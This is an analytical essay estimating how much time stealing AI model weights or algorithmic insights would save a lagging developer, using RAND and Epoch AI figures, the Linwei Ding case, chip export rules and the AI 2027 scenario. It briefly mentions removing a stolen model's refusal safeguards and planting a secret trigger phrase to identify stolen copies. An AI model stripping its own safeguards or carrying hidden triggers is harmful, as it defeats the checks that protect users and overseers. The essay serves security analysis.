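A follower that stole a rival's weights would have the trained model itself, so it could skip building and training its own. A developer that only trains on the answers of a rival's model still has to do that work. No developer seems to have publicly confirmed that a rival stole the weights of a leading model, so estimates of the time saved rely on arithmetic and on thefts of related secrets. For a model already on sale, the arithmetic gives a saving of a few months. Stealing an unreleased model that can do AI research might save far more time, if the follower has the chips to run it.

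### How weights differ from a blueprint

Unlike a copied aircraft or chip, stolen weights don't have to be manufactured. Tupolev had complete B-29s to measure and still needed 23 months to get a copy into the air. CXMT began mass production about seven years after Park copied Samsung's process. Weights are a computer file, perhaps several terabytes in size, and every copy is identical to the original. With the code that runs the model and enough suitable chips, the follower has the same product as the leader. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organization RAND, that possessing the file gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability" without any further research.

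The thief needs the code because the file holds only tables of numbers. The tables' shapes show much of the architecture. If the file contains 80 similar groups of tables, for example, the model probably has 80 layers. But the tables do not specify every calculation the model performs between them. Engineers without the code would have to work out the missing steps by trial and error. A large mistake would produce gibberish, which is easy to notice, but a small one might only make the model slightly worse than the original.

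| What the follower wants to know | What it can learn from the weights |
| --- | --- |
| Architecture | Most of it |
| Behavior | Everything it has the time and chips to test |
| Training data | Some passages the model has memorized |
| Training methods | Little, apart from design choices visible in the architecture |
| Failed experiments | Almost nothing |

Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* mentions a possible exception. If a company had trained the model on its internal documents, a thief might get trade secrets by asking it questions. Banerjee also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already stolen many of the company's methods.

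A follower could run the stolen model as it is, adapt it to its own purposes, or use it to help build a successor. Running it saves the wait for an equally good model, and adapting it saves a training run. How much it saves in building a successor depends mostly on whether the model can do research.

### Illustration 1: a model already on sale

Suppose a follower is seven months behind the leader, which is the average lag that Epoch AI measured for Chinese developers. It steals a model two months after release and needs one month to get it running. It therefore has the model three months after release, while its own work would have produced an equally good one after seven. So

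time saved = lag − months from release to theft − months to deploy = 7 − 2 − 1 = 4 months.

How much stolen weights would save a follower depends a good deal on the lag and the date of the theft. In every row, the follower takes one month to deploy the model.

| Follower's lag | Date of the theft | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 2 months before release | 8 months |
| 7 months | 2 months after release | 4 months |
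| 7 months | 6 months after release | None |
| 4 months | 2 months after release | 1 month |
| 14 months | 2 months after release | 11 months |

In the original example, the follower has a better model for four months than any it has built itself, but it is never ahead of the leader, which already had that model. Once the follower's own model is ready, the stolen one is of little further use, and the lag returns to seven months unless the stolen model has sped up the follower's research.

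Stealing a model's weights saves a follower money only if it cancels its own training run, and then it will have nothing newer when the stolen model goes out of date. A cautious follower would keep training, so the theft would save it time but hardly any research spending.

The follower may also have had some access to the model already, as in the distillation cases. A stolen copy would let it use the model without the leader seeing its queries or cutting it off. That independence could matter more to an army or an intelligence service than to a company.

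Banerjee doubts that a thief could make much money by selling the public access to a stolen model. A state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, and if the owner had not yet released the model, it could do so and charge less than the thief. The thief might sell the weights to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, but Banerjee isn't sure they would be worth that much. The owner could also recognize a stolen copy if it had trained the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase.

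### Adapting the model

A follower with the weights can keep training the model, which a customer who only receives answers cannot do. The follower can train the model on its own documents or improve the model's Chinese. It can also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, which Banerjee lists as one reason to steal weights.

Adapting a model takes far less computing power than making one. As an invented example, suppose the leader trained a model on 20 trillion tokens and the follower adapts it with 4 billion. For a model of a given size, the computing power needed for this kind of training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the follower needs

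4 billion ÷ 20 trillion = 0.02%

of what the leader used. Teaching the model difficult new skills by reinforcement learning would take much more. Even so, the follower has skipped the main training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months. If it could never have afforded such a run, it has gained a model it could not have made, but it has not saved the price of the run, because it would not have spent that money.

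Weights also make distillation more effective, because they give the follower the teacher model's output probabilities as well as its text. The follower can collect as many examples as its chips can generate, without having to hide its requests. A follower with few chips might gain most by turning the stolen model into a smaller one that needs less compute to run.

### Building a successor

To build a better model than the one it stole, a follower needs data, training methods and a sense of which ideas are worth trying. The weights supply little of this. They show what the leader settled on, which can spare the follower some failed approaches, much as knowing the size of a working warhead can help a weapons designer. But they don't show which of the leader's choices improved the model.

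Epoch AI reports that most of the computing power AI companies pay for goes to experiments, and stolen weights contain none of the results. But a follower can learn from other sources. Epoch describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. So a capable follower might have worked out a secret method in less than a year even without theft.

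### Why RAND thinks stolen insights could save years

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied methods that a model's weights don't contain. They use the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, whether by improving training, improving a model that is already trained, or making it run faster. The study builds on RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights also exist in code, documents, conversations and many employees' memories.

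They argue that the theft of insights could "compress years of AI progress" for an adversary. Their main evidence is that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over a year, that is

2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8,

or roughly a threefold gain. A stolen model also goes out of date, whereas a better training method can improve every model the follower trains afterward. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. Someone who had stolen it before its inventors published it would not have had a finished model, but could have made every later one more useful.

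The formula from the distillation estimate gives a rough idea of what such methods are worth in time. Suppose a follower steals a year's worth of insights that it lacks, equal to a threefold increase in computing power. RAND's study puts the growth in computing power for training leading models at about fivefold a year. If the follower's computing power grows that fast and its methods improve threefold a year, its effective computing power grows fifteenfold. The theft then saves

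ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.41 years,

or about five months. If the follower can't get any more chips, better methods are its only way to improve, and the same theft saves

ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1 year.

Stolen insights therefore save more time for a follower whose supply of chips has stopped growing. Such a follower would save several years only if it lacked several years' worth of the leader's methods, which seems unlikely for a developer that trails by only seven months. A country just starting out could lack that much, but it would have more trouble using what it stole.

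Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent, though a thief without these might sell it. They add that an insight may give an advantage for years or only for weeks, depending on how soon others discover it.

The claim about years is a judgment rather than a measurement, since the study did not try to estimate the value of stealing any particular insight. It consulted 20 experts, most of whom specialized in security, and listed only one as an expert in AI research. This makes it a better guide to how hard insights are to protect than to how much time they save. The study uses DeepSeek as its example of offsetting weak hardware with good methods, and attributes this partly to DeepSeek's own innovations and partly to distillation, not to stolen insights.

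### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved Linwei Ding, an engineer who joined Google in May 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan.

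The pages described the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). They included plans for chips Google designed to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. The reports do not mention model weights. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

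In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, but he upheld the trade-secret convictions. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

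No public evidence shows that the theft saved anyone time. Ding founded the company in 2023, and the authorities arrested him in March 2024, so he had about a year at most to use the material. Building Google's chips from the plans would also have required a capable manufacturer, and few Chinese factories could make them. The software might have been more useful, but mainly to a company that already owned thousands of chips and had trouble making them work together.

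### Illustration 2: an unreleased model that does research

The saving could be much larger if the stolen model can help with AI research. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, measures this help with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on its methods in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments.

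Suppose a follower steals an unreleased model with a multiplier of 3 and uses it for six months. It does 18 months' worth of research in that time and gains

(3 − 1) × 6 = 12 months.

Now suppose it has only half the computing power needed to get that multiplier. If the extra speed is proportional to the number of copies it can run, the multiplier falls from 3 to 2, and the follower gains

(2 − 1) × 6 = 6 months.

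The months saved are months of research on methods. *AI 2027* attributes only about half of AI progress to better methods and the rest to more computing power, which a stolen model doesn't provide. If computing power keeps growing at its normal pace, overall progress speeds up by about half as much as research on methods does.

| | Full computing power | Half the computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
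| Progress multiplier | 3 | 2 |
| Research done in six months | 18 months' worth | 12 months' worth |
| Research gained | 12 months | 6 months |
| Overall progress gained | 6 months | 3 months |

The assumption about copies could be wrong in either direction. In the scenario, 200,000 copies of a later model do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but speed up the company's research only fourfold. If extra copies add so little, a follower with half as many would lose less than half the benefit. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so a follower that took chips from experiments to run more copies might gain very little.

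The example also overstates the value of the theft by comparing the stolen model with no AI help at all. If the follower already had a model with a multiplier of 2, and enough chips for either model, the theft would raise its multiplier to 3 and gain it six months of research instead of 12.

The real multiplier is hard to estimate. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the help companies got from their own models was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Several stronger models have come out since.

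### Computing power as the limit

A follower needs few chips to try out a stolen model. A two-terabyte model would fit on fifteen Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Three servers with eight of these chips each would also leave room for the data the model handles while running. Many companies and most governments could obtain three such servers.

Using the model as a research workforce takes far more computing power. In one month of the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company runs 250,000 copies of its best model on 6% of its chips and uses another 25% for experiments. The company has about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, so its experiments use about 5% of the world total, half of what the scenario gives to all of China. A Chinese developer with the same model could run plenty of copies but couldn't test nearly as many ideas.

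The weights also contain the results of computing that the leader has already done. Limits on chip sales make a finished model more tempting to steal, because the follower cannot buy the chips to train one, but the same limits make the stolen model harder to use on a large scale.

The United States changed its chip export rules several times in 2026. On January 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, began reviewing sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Sellers must meet conditions that include testing in the United States and safeguards against remote use by others, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

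The other changes concerned chips outside China. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance issued on May 31 that companies headquartered in China need a license for advanced chips even when a foreign subsidiary buys them, but it did not require existing data centers to stop operating. Quartz (2026) reports that some Chinese companies may already have obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

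A Chinese developer can also rent chips in someone else's data center. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict this, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. On November 19, a new BIS rule began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

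Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). That implies a delay of about six months for every release, while the theft in the first illustration saved four months once. Moonshot has a reason to stress the harm, but even half that delay would cancel most of the stolen model's benefit by the second release.

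### How quickly a stolen model loses value

A stolen model stays as good as it was, but newer ones do the same work more cheaply. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves every

12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 3.2 months.

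A task that costs $100 on the day of the theft would cost about $43 on newer models four months later, $22 after seven months and $8 after a year. The follower could keep using the stolen model but would miss these savings. This would be a particular problem for a follower short of chips, because the old model needs more computing power for each task.

The best models also keep getting better. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the top score on its combined index of benchmarks had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a model stolen on the day it took the lead would be almost five points behind the leader four months later. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by about that much in November 2026.

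A follower that expects only one chance to steal a model has to decide when to do it. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders wonder whether to take the current model or wait for a better one, knowing that the American company will tighten its security after a theft and might do so even before one. Banerjee agrees that a thief might get only one chance, but wouldn't be surprised if it got many. With several chances, a thief could replace each stolen model as it went out of date.

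### Whether a theft could decide a race

Banerjee argues that theft matters little because of open-weight models. If they are only a couple of months behind the best closed models, stealing a closed model saves a follower only a couple of months. The argument is sound for released models, and the first illustration shows how quickly the saving shrinks as the lag gets shorter. But it depends on companies continuing to release strong open models, and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba and Meta have both wavered on this.

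Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models that speed up research. A lagging country would find it much easier to overtake the leader if it stole a model that made research five times as fast. By the method of the second illustration, three months with such a model would give the country 12 extra months of research, if it had enough chips.

*AI 2027* tells a story about this possibility. In mid-2026 a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, trails the American leader, OpenBrain, by about six months. China has 12% of the world's AI computing power and begins to pool it. In January 2027 OpenBrain has an unreleased model, Agent-2, that triples the speed of its research, and in February China steals the weights. By August DeepCent has deployed Agent-2 and is training it further. It is two months behind OpenBrain and progressing only half as fast, mainly because it has fewer chips.

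The theft accounts for only part of the four months by which DeepCent narrows the gap. China has also brought its researchers and chips together, and a spy has passed on the design of OpenBrain's next model. Measuring the lag in months is also misleading, because a follower could be fewer months behind than ever while its models are further behind in what they can do. By August OpenBrain does research at 25 times the old speed, so two months of its work equal about 50 months at that speed, while DeepCent works at only 10 times the old speed.

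The numbers in the scenario are assumptions, so they are not evidence of what a theft would save, but the story does show what the AI Futures Project thinks a theft's value depends on. Russia also steals methods from American companies in the story but gets little use out of them, because it has no large AI project of its own. In July 2025, after the scenario was published, the group delayed its median forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by a year and a half, while still treating 2027 as a serious possibility. Its later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, includes a similar theft, in which a Chinese company more than six months behind again takes an unreleased model.

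*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that in the scenario the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities barely change. If other countries and companies also became much more capable, a lead of a few months, or a theft that closed it, would be less decisive. The objection is strongest where defenders can protect themselves with slightly older models, and weaker if the newest model can do something that no amount of work by older ones can counter.

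Epoch AI has a different reason to doubt that a theft would let the follower keep up. It expects AI research to favor companies with more chips, because they can run more copies of their best models. A theft would give the follower as good a model as the leader has, but the leader could run that model on more chips to build the next one. The follower would then have to steal the new model too, or train its own with fewer chips.
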